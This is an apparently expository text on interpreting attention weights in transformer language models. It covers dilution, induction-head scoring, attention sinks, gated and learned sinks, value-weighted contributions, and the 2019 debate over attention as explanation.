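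For whole passages, the researcher can compare the attention weights on two spans that appear word for word in both contexts, such as the sentence with the answer and a distracting sentence. Added text reduces both weights by the same proportion, so their ratio changes only if the spans' attention scores change.

A third option is to replace the added text with filler of the same length, like the bread article in the Sydney comparison. This also keeps the remaining tokens the same distances apart, which matters because the rotary method makes attention scores depend on distance.

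### A joint study of hidden states and attention

Yousefi and colleagues, whose work on straight lines was described earlier, used a second task to study attention in Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. They built 100 sentences from ten names and ten activities and combined them into short puzzles. In one, Patricia is reading a book and Joseph is swimming. Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia, and he is Joseph's neighbour. The model has to say what Oliver is doing. The sentence about Patricia is informative and the one about Joseph is a distraction. They varied the order of the sentences, so the informative one wasn't always first.

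Adding one solved puzzle to the prompt made both models significantly more accurate and changed their hidden states. In a representational similarity analysis, the hidden states for puzzles whose answers involve the same activity became more alike in both models. Those for puzzles whose questions are about the same person became significantly more alike only in Vicuna. When the researchers combined both properties and tested five layers, the change was significant in several of Vicuna's layers but only in layer 60 of Llama-2.

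To measure attention, they fed each puzzle and the model's response back into the model and merged the weights of all heads in a layer. With R for the response, S for the informative sentence and P for the whole prompt, their attention ratio is

ratio = (Σᵢ∈R Σⱼ∈S aᵢⱼ / |S|) ÷ (Σᵢ∈R Σⱼ∈P aᵢⱼ / |P|)

where |S| and |P| are numbers of tokens. The solved puzzle raised this ratio, most strongly in the middle layers. When they merged heads by taking the highest weight, the ratio rose in all five layers they tested in Vicuna and in all but the last in Llama-2. When they took the mean, it rose in all but the last layer of both models. In both models, a higher ratio also went with correct answers.

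But the denominator appears to include the solved puzzle. The formula averages over the whole prompt, the sample prompts contain that puzzle, and the paper doesn't mention excluding it. The captions describe attention to informative versus uninformative content, which suggests a comparison of two sentences, but the formula doesn't compare them.

This matters because the added puzzle more than doubles the prompt, from 28 words to 63 in the Vicuna samples. To illustrate the effect with a toy calculation, suppose each word is one token, and the exponentiated score is 200 for the start token, 10 for each of the five informative tokens, and 1 for every other token.

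| | Without solved puzzle | With solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 272 | 307 |
| Weight of one informative token | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Attention ratio | 1.03 | 2.05 |

The ratio doubles although no score has changed and the informative sentence has lost weight. The attention sink at the start increases the effect. It absorbs most of the weight in both prompts, so the new tokens take little weight from the informative sentence but still count in full towards |P|.

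The reported rise is therefore weak evidence that the models attended more selectively to the informative sentence, though they may have done so. Prompt length alone would tend to raise the ratio in every layer, but the differences between layers must have another cause. Comparing attention to the informative sentence with attention to the distracting one would show whether the models became more selective, since both sentences appear in the puzzle with or without the solved example. Adding the example also added the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", so the prompts without it would need the same labels.

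The correlation with accuracy has similar problems. If it pools prompts with and without the solved puzzle, it could arise just because adding the puzzle raises both accuracy and the ratio. It could also arise from the response itself. A correct response, such as "Oliver is reading a book", repeats words from the informative sentence, and a head that helps copy a phrase attends to the original while the model writes the copy. Higher attention to the informative sentence may then reflect an answer the model has already begun. Measuring attention at the last token of the prompt, before the response starts, would avoid this.

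### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Researchers can identify attention heads that help copy text by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition makes the next token predictable. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

A common version of the test works like this:

1. Draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones in the vocabulary, and repeat the sequence four times.
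2. Run the model and save every head's attention pattern.
3. For the previous-token score, average the weight that each token gives to the one directly before it.
4. For the induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, take each token from the second repetition on and add up its weight on the tokens that directly followed its earlier copies. Then average over tokens and over several random sequences.

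If a sequence repeats "cup tree nine", an induction head at the second "cup" attends to the first "tree". A head that puts all its attention there scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly scores between 0.01 and 0.02. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the test to sequences of speech tokens as well as text.

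The two scores identify the two halves of an induction circuit, such as the pair of heads that completed "Dursley" in an earlier example. But high scores alone don't prove that two particular heads work together.

Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tested the previous-token head and the induction head in two-layer models. He replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row preserved another 10 per cent, so the description based on single-token matches left out some of what this head does.

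*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested the connection between the layers by taking the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserting it into an untrained copy. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. These heads were untrained, so the information from the earlier layer must have caused the increase, but a whole layer's output may contain more than the identity of the previous token.

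An induction score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) measures this tendency with a separate copying score, calculated from the head's weight matrices. A note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* explains that some heads that match repeated text in real documents get unusually low scores on the test sequences if the start token is left out.

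Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and found that induction heads formed at about the same time that in-context learning improved sharply. They consider the evidence that these heads contribute to in-context learning to be strong and causal for small models, but mostly correlational for large ones.

The scores could help interpret the puzzle experiment. A researcher would classify the heads on random tokens, then plot the attention shift for each class. If only heads with high induction scores attend more to the informative sentence, and only after the response has begun to repeat it, copying probably explains the shift.

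### Heads that attend to the relevant document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, scored attention heads on ordinary text. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions that people had typed into Google, each with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. For each head, they added up the attention weight on the relevant document and averaged the total over the response tokens. Only 2 of the 672 heads scored above 0.2, and 37 scored above 0.1, mostly in layers 8 to 18 of 28. Zhu and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

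The table shows the average weights for the highest-scoring head. The rows for correct and wrong answers include only questions the model could answer when given the relevant document alone.

| Case | Relevant document | All irrelevant documents | Highest irrelevant document | Start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document alone | 0.555 | – | – | 0.187 |
| Among 20, correct answer | 0.290 | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
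| Among 20, wrong answer | 0.106 | 0.612 | 0.202 | 0.093 |

These figures allow an estimate of how much of the change is dilution. If dilution were the only effect, the relevant document would keep 55.5 per cent of the weight not given to the irrelevant documents. For correct answers, that is 0.555 × (1 − 0.437) = 0.31, close to the measured 0.290. For wrong answers, it is 0.22, about twice the measured 0.106. So when the model answered correctly, adding 19 documents did little more than dilute the head's attention, but when it answered wrongly, the relevant document also received a smaller share of the remaining weight than before. The estimate is rough because it combines averages over different questions and responses.

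The same calculation suggests that dilution could explain the lower weight on the start token, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that long contexts "activate" more attention. For correct answers, dilution alone would reduce the weight from 0.187 to 0.105, slightly below the measured 0.114.

A wrong response may also contain text copied from an irrelevant document, and the copying would raise the weight on that document during generation. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the weights directly. Their method replaces π, a head's total weight on the relevant document, with π^τ and rescales the other weights so that the sum stays 1. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.85.

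Sharply raising the attention weight on the relevant document in the top 20 contextual heads increased the model's accuracy from 59 to 91.6 per cent, higher than the 84.7 per cent it achieved when given only that document. Reducing the weight to almost nothing lowered accuracy to 32.0 per cent, close to the 27.6 per cent it achieved without the document. A milder increase, applied to fewer than 20 random heads, improved accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent. Attention in the contextual heads therefore influences the answer. But the strongest increase produces weights far above those the model normally computes, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show how much ordinary differences in attention affect the answer.

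### Attention to higher-scoring examples

In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) examined whether models attend more to higher-scoring examples. They gave each model eight of its own earlier outputs, each with a numerical score, and asked it to write a new one that would score higher. The outputs were prompts meant to improve answers to reading or maths questions, or to elicit harmful information. For each example, they averaged the attention weight from the newly generated tokens to the example's tokens.

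In Llama3-8B, the correlation between an example's score and its attention weight averaged 0.31 over all layers and heads, and peaked at 0.54 at layer 25 of 32. In Llama3-70B, it averaged 0.43 and peaked at 0.71. Chance probably inflates the peaks somewhat, because each is the maximum over all layers.

The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Kaneko and Baldwin listed them from lowest to highest score, so the highest-scoring one always came last, closest to the new text. They used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on ranks, and each example's rank by score was the same as its rank by position. The correlation of attention with position must therefore also be 0.31. A model that attends more to recent text would produce the same result.

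Some of Kaneko and Baldwin's controls test whether a preference for recent text explains the correlation between quality and attention. Averaged over all models, the correlation was 0.45 when the prompt in the reading task showed the scores as decimals and 0.04 when it left them out. If the examples stayed in the same order, a preference for recent text would have kept the correlation high, so the printed scores must matter. Kaneko and Baldwin also fitted a regression with score, position and similarity to the query as predictors, and the score had the largest effect in the heads that seemed to track it. But score and position rise together in a sorted list, so a regression can't separate their effects well.

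They identified those heads by correlating the scores with raw query-key products to avoid dilution. Halving the output of these heads in Llama3-8B weakened the relation between an example's score and the change in its probability by 35 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for random heads. This is evidence that the heads help the model use the scores. Listing the examples in random order would show more directly how much of the attention pattern depends on the scores themselves.

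### Methods that force attention to move

"Attention reallocation" normally means a shift in attention that a researcher observes when the context changes, but some papers use the phrase for methods that make attention move. *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, Attention Reallocation via an Adaptive Context Hub (ARACH), on GPT-2 small. ARACH pairs every ordinary token with an extra "hub" token that can attend to the text up to that point. The ordinary token can attend to both its hub token and the earlier text. Subtracting 0.5 from the hub tokens' scores multiplies their unnormalised weights by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, which keeps them from taking too much attention.

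Without any training, ARACH raised GPT-2's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 46.9 to 50.4 per cent. On a test of story endings, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. The hub tokens received about as much attention as the first token lost. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model benefits because a summary of the text replaces the attention sink. But the hub tokens also add a new route for information, so the improvement may not come from the weaker sink.

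*FocuSFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that changes the model's weights. In one text of 4,096 tokens, an average of 41.4 per cent of attention across 28 layers went to the context's content after FocuSFT, compared with 13.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper uses "attention dilution" more broadly, to include attention to the first token and other favoured positions.

Zhu and colleagues add vectors called focus directions to the queries and keys of contextual heads. Unlike their method with τ, this doesn't require anyone to mark the relevant document when the model runs. Adding the vectors raised accuracy on the 20-document task from 59.4 to at most 67.1 per cent, and most of the extra attention weight on the relevant document came from the start token. On a broader set of long-context tasks with 32,000 tokens, the best setting raised the same model's average score only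 from 54.3 to 54.6.

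## Why a large attention weight can carry little information

In many models, the first token of a text is an attention sink, meaning that it receives far more attention than any later token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured this in a model with 15 billion parameters. Averaged over all layers, the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention weight, and in layer 21 it received 83 per cent. Most of this weight has very little effect, which matters when comparing attention in two contexts.

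### How an attention sink forms

Suppose a head's job is to find the subject of a verb, and the current token isn't a verb.

1. Softmax gives every visible position a weight above zero, and the weights have to sum to 1. The head can't attend to nothing.
2. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all the values it can see to the residual stream, which is no use at this token.
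3. Every later position can see the first token, so all of them can put their spare weight there. The first token can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start token, its key and value in each layer are always the same.
4. Training can therefore give this token a key that matches most queries and a value close to zero. The head puts its weight there and adds almost nothing.

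*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to an apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the start token.

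The first token's keys are also short, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). The token can still get the highest score, because a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. With a query of length 10, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 18, while a key of length 8 at a cosine of 0.1 gives 8.

The rule that attention weights sum to 1 doesn't produce a sink on its own. Rizwan and colleagues changed only the training objective of a small softmax model, and almost all of its sink disappeared. Their models have about a million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

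Published figures for attention sinks don't all measure the same thing. Barbero and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, meaning that their average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. Their introduction gives almost the same figure for the share of attention weight that falls on the first token in a typical prompt.

### Massive activations

The hidden state of a sink token often has a few entries, called massive activations, that are far larger than the rest. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the largest entry in each layer's hidden states averaged 1,053. An MLP in an early layer adds these values to the residual stream, which carries them through the later layers.

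Normalisation partly explains how such a large hidden state can produce a short value vector. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the others are around 1. Normalisation divides them all by about 16, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others about 0.06. The token's key and value in each head then depend almost entirely on the weights that the head's matrices give to the large entry. If those weights are large in the key matrix and close to zero in the value matrix, the token gets a distinctive key and a short value vector.

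Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the attention sink forms in the smallest GPT-2 model. Every query includes a learned constant, the query bias. Because this bias is the same at every reading position, its dot product with the keys raises the attention scores of some positions over others regardless of the rest of the query. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for the position number to each embedding. The MLP in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations, and the key matrices of later layers turn those into keys that point in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

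They tested each part of this mechanism on 300 texts of 40 tokens.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| Position vector 1 replaced with position vector 2 | 0.017 |
| MLP-processed position vectors of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three columns of the key matrices that read the massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
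| Three random columns of the key matrices set to zero | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on the position, not the token there. Many newer models have strong sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks in different ways, so a method that removes the sink from one model may fail on another.

### Do sinks limit mixing?

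Each attention layer mixes the states of different tokens, and after many layers or over a long text these states can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help by slowing this down, since a head that attends mostly to the first token brings in little from the others.

Their argument starts from how much the final hidden state at position j changes when the input at position i changes slightly. They derive an upper limit for this sensitivity:

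|∂hⱼ(final) / ∂hᵢ(input)| ≤ Cᴸ × Σ over paths (product of the attention weights along the path)

Here L is the number of layers, C is a constant that limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and a path is a route that information can take from i to j through the layers. The weights are sums over heads, with a small addition when a token passes information to itself. If a path crosses two layers with a weight of 0.4 in each, it contributes 0.16. If a sink takes three quarters of each weight, the weights fall to 0.1 and the path contributes 0.01.

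To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the hidden states changed across tokens and layers. Without the start token, the change spread much further and attention patterns became smoother. If their account is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report the first effect in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves.

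This is good evidence that sinks reduce mixing in trained models, but weaker evidence that models develop sinks for this reason. Gemma learned to rely on the start token during training, so removing the token puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, but changing a word can change them too. The experiment also matters for context comparisons because, without the start token, a changed word may appear to affect the rest of the text more than it normally would.

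### What a sink does to a context comparison

A fall in the sink's weight can look like a shift of attention towards a particular sentence. Suppose one head divides its weight like this in two contexts:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Relevant sentence | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rest of the text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Relevant sentence's share of the text's weight | 0.25 | 0.25 |

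In context B, the weight on the relevant sentence doubles, but so does the weight on the rest of the text. The head copies more from the text, which may well affect the output, but it is no more selective.

Dilution lowers the weight on a sink too, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that its measure of sinks tends to fall in longer texts. Length also affects weights averaged over reading positions, because tokens near the beginning have few positions to attend to and so give each one more weight. In a text of 160 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token an average of 0.029 over the other 159 positions. Rizwan and colleagues use 1/160, or about 0.006, as the value for even attention, which makes a sink look more extreme than it is. Ran-Milo and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring only the second half of each text.

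Many researchers drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This shows how a head divides its attention among the other tokens, but it can enlarge tiny differences. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.98 in two contexts. Word A has a weight of 0.012 and word B has 0.008 in the first context, and these weights are swapped in the second. After rescaling, A's weight is 0.6 in the first context and 0.4 in the second. Rescaling has multiplied a difference of 0.004 by 50, but the head still contributes little from either word unless their value vectors are very long.

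Averaging over rescaled heads makes this worse because it counts a nearly inactive head as much as one that gives half its weight to the text. Reporting the sink's weight next to the rescaled shares shows readers which heads are active.

### Gates, learned sinks and sparse attention

A gate gives a head another way to do nothing. After the head has mixed the values, Qiu and colleagues multiply each entry of the result by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state:

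output = mixture ⊙ sigmoid(W_g x)

If a head's gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. The researchers trained several versions of their model to find which features of the gate remove the attention sink. The last column gives the largest hidden-state entry in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Version | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Largest entry |
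|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gates for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One set of gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gates on the values, before mixing | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gates that are the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gates that can't fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row supports the explanation of sinks given above. If the gate can't close, the head still has the same problem, and the sink stays almost as strong. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate and can close it depending on the current token.

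Gating the values reduces the largest entry in the hidden states by 88 per cent, but the first token still receives 29.7 per cent of the attention weight. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an attention sink doesn't require massive activations. They also write that these gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but in their own results it falls by more than a third.

A strong sink did little harm at the lengths the models were trained on. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, and the ungated model scored 79.5. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.7. Rizwan and colleagues found that gating did not reduce the sink in the same way in their models, though those models may again be too small to show the effect.

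A gated model's attention weights are easier to read, but they don't include the gate's effect. If a head gives a sentence a weight of 0.6 and all the head's gate values are 0.05, the sentence contributes as much as it would with a weight of 0.03 and no gate. Comparing two contexts in a gated model therefore requires recording the gate values too.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink instead. Each head has an extra number b that takes part in the softmax like the score of an additional position:

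aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

In the toy head from the first section, the exponentials for "the marinated lamb" summed to 11.37. If exp(b) is also 11.37, the three weights of 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18 are halved. The recorded weights on real tokens then sum to 0.5, but the ratios between them don't change. The other half of the attention has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the head's output.

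Lai and colleagues tried such a learned sink while developing the attention method for MiniMax-M3. In some heads it took much of the attention that would otherwise go to the first token, but in others it received little and the first token remained a sink. The learned sink also didn't consistently improve the model's predictions, so they left it out. Attention weights recorded from a model with learned sinks may therefore still show the first token acting as a sink.

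Sparse attention doesn't remove sinks either, even when the model can skip the beginning of the text. Lai and colleagues first forced every head to include the opening block of 128 tokens. When they dropped this rule, the model still learned to select that block in all layers, and every head they show from two layers gave the first token a large share of its attention. Selecting the block also brings in the other 127 tokens, which are ordinary text, so it doesn't show that the model needed the opening sentences.

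### Weighting each position by what the head copies

A better measure of a position's contribution takes the value vector into account. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed such a correction in 2020, and it follows from the formula for a head's output. The output projection is linear, so it can be applied to each value separately:

output at i = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O vⱼ)

Each term in the sum is the vector that one position contributes. Because attention weights are never negative, the length of this vector is

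|aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ| = aᵢⱼ |W_O vⱼ|

The length has to be measured after the output projection, because the projection can stretch some values and shrink others. In a gated model, the gate multiplies vⱼ before W_O does.

The example below shows three positions in one head, with the remaining weight of 0.25 spread over other tokens. The last column gives how far each contribution points towards a particular answer, calculated as the contribution's length times its cosine with the answer's direction.

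| Position | Weight | Length of W_O v | Weight × length | Cosine with answer | Towards answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Word A | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Word B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The start token has six times the attention weight of word A, but its contribution is only a fifth as long. Word A's contribution is the longest, but it lies at a right angle to the answer's direction, so it doesn't directly change the answer's logit. Word B's contribution does directly change the logit, even though word B has the smallest attention weight of the three.

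Lengths also don't add up the way weights do. If two positions each have a weight of 0.1 and contribute the vectors (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), each vector has a length of 0.3, but they sum to zero. Shifting attention from one position to the other could change the output considerably even if the sum of the lengths stayed the same.

### Ranking heads by what they write towards the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use direction to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. With u for the correct answer token's row of the unembedding matrix, the contribution of position j through a head at step t is

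φₜⱼ = u · (aₜⱼ W_O vⱼ)

One test of the method used NoLiMa, a set of questions whose answers a model can't find by matching words. In one example, the relevant phrase is "Eiffel Tower" and the answer is "Yuki". An attention head with a weight of 0.30 on the phrase contributes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while another with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

A head's score is based on the sum of φ over the relevant passage minus the average sum over passages of equal length elsewhere in the text. This difference is averaged over the answer tokens in questions that the model answered correctly. The subtraction removes contributions that a head makes equally from every position.

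They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing each head's query with its average over other texts, so the query no longer carried anything specific to the question. They tested the model on 800 other NoLiMa trials and compared the result with a ranking by Wu and colleagues, which scores a head higher when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model generates. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct ones. The score was 0.401 with no heads disabled.

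| How heads were chosen | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching, on a test of literal copying | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The model could still recall facts and do arithmetic without the 50 highest-scoring heads, so not every task requires them.

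Besides using value vectors, the new ranking, Logit-Contribution Scoring, differs from the old one by comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text. Gema and colleagues therefore tested a version that makes the same comparison with attention weights alone. Disabling its top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, about halfway between the two rankings' scores of 0.292 and 0.000. Roughly half of the new ranking's advantage on this model thus comes from the comparison between passages, and the other half from what the heads write. On Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the attention-only version and Logit-Contribution Scoring did about equally well. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better, with a score of 0.118 after 20 heads were disabled, compared with 0.369 for Logit-Contribution Scoring.

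Results on other tasks also varied by model. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On the same test, disabling the heads from the token-matching ranking had a larger effect in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

The method risks circularity because it selects heads that write towards the answer and then shows that the answer suffers without them. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as writing towards the answer from other parts of the text. This hardly affected the model. But a head also gets a negative score if it pushes against the answer when it reads the relevant passage, and disabling such a head probably wouldn't hurt the model's performance. The control would be cleaner if it included only heads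 that make a large positive contribution to the answer from other parts of the text.

The score also counts only what a head adds directly to the answer's logit. It leaves out heads that prepare information for later layers, such as the previous-token head in the "Dursley" example, whose output helps another head find "ley". This could explain why many of the highest-scoring heads are in late layers. Gema and colleagues checked two models with activation patching and again found the most important heads in the upper layers, but only two of the top ten heads were the same under both methods in one model, and three in the other. They therefore interpret the top heads as important collectively rather than individually.

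### Rewriting a context as a change to the weights

The next MLP layer receives only the vector that results from the attention weights, not the weights themselves. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a context on this vector can be rewritten as a change to the MLP's weights.

Let a be the output of the attention layer at one token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the context, the matrix has to change by some ΔW such that

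(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

Of all the matrices that satisfy this, the one with the smallest entries overall is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / |a|²

For example, take a = (2, 0), δ = (0, 1) and a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Then Wδ = (2, 4), and ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Multiplying a by the changed matrix gives (4, 10), the same as multiplying (2, 1) by the original. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so ΔW has rank 1, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. When the block also has residual connections, the rewriting also needs an added vector, like those used in steering. In a 10-layer transformer, the original model with the context and the changed model without it agreed to about one part in a million.

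Attention weights affect ΔW only through δ, so two contexts that produce different attention patterns but the same attention output correspond to the same weight change.

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model, and even if another kind of layer replaces attention. It therefore doesn't show that the model learns from its context. The model never computes ΔW, and a researcher can calculate it only after running the model with and without the context. Each token also needs its own ΔW, whereas an ordinary update from training is a single change that works for every later input.

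Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive context tokens as steps of gradient descent, the usual method for training a model. They acknowledge that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way. For a simplified model with linear attention, they choose the weights by hand so that the steps match gradient descent on a real regression problem. This proves that such a model can learn from its context through gradient descent steps, but not that trained language models do.

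The evidence for learning comes from their experiments, in which small transformers predict the values of linear functions from examples. As the number of examples grew, the implicit weight changes reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. The experiments also tested whether one fixed weight change could replace a context for every query. When fitted to enough queries, up to 100, the change worked almost as well on new queries as on the ones used for fitting. That test used a single-layer transformer, so it is unclear whether one fixed change could replace a long conversation in a large language model.

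## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Many text classifiers of the 2010s had only one attention layer, and therefore one attention weight per word. Researchers often highlighted the high-weight words in a text and presented them as the reason for the model's answer. In 2019, several groups tested whether the weights justified this explanation. Most of the models they tested were recurrent text classifiers, which differ from today's language models in ways that affect the conclusions.

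### Two requirements for an explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and changing them should change the prediction.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text one word at a time in each direction and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The hidden state at each word can therefore contain information from the whole text. The attention layer mixes these hidden states into one vector, which a final layer turns into a prediction.

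They measured importance in two ways. The gradient estimates how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures the change in the prediction. To compare the resulting rankings with the ranking by attention weight, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

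Two rankings with a τ of 0.4 agree on the order of 70 per cent of the pairs. The table gives average values for some of the datasets. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
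| Hospital notes without diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking lowers τ. Irrelevant words also affect τ between the two importance measures, but those measures still generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

To test the second requirement, they shuffled the attention weights of trained models among the words 100 times. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, and the model gave a score of 0.01, near the negative end of the scale. Shuffling changed this score by a median of only 0.006. The search found weights that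 emphasised "was" instead and produced the same score. They found similar cases in all their datasets.

The formula for the prediction shows how this can happen. Leaving out a constant, it is

p = sigmoid(Σₜ αₜ sₜ)

where αₜ is the attention weight on word t and sₜ is the score that the final layer would give to that word's hidden state alone. Suppose an LSTM has spread the sentiment of a review over three words, so that their scores are −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the weights are, p then lies between 0.009 and 0.011.

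Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention weight away from a few words changed the prediction considerably, probably because those words determine the answer.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the narrower question of whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states that enter the attention layer, without considering the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

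They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But in the vast majority of texts, removing the highest weight did not change the predicted class. This is weak evidence against attention weights as explanations, because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

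A second test allows for such repetition. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed, so a better ranking needs fewer removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose hidden states contained some context, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The gradient has an advantage here because it estimates the effect of changing a weight, which is close to what the test measures. Still, the result shows that the largest weights often did not belong to the hidden states that the decision depended on most.

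The researchers had to remove more of the text to change the predicted class when the hidden states contained more context. They often had to remove much of it with recurrent networks, and less with convolutional networks, which mix each word only with its near neighbours. When nothing mixed the words before the attention layer, they had to remove far less, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. These results fit the last column of the table above.

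### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each text, after training, so no model had computed them. The search was also easy, because a film review in the dataset has 179 words on average, and a huge number of weightings of 179 scores give the same sum.

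Their more general objection is that a second explanation does not refute the first. If two witnesses tell a judge the same thing and the judge relies on the first, the judge still used the first witness's testimony, even though the second's would have led to the same verdict. Jain and Wallace had conceded that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they thought a model should then highlight all of them.

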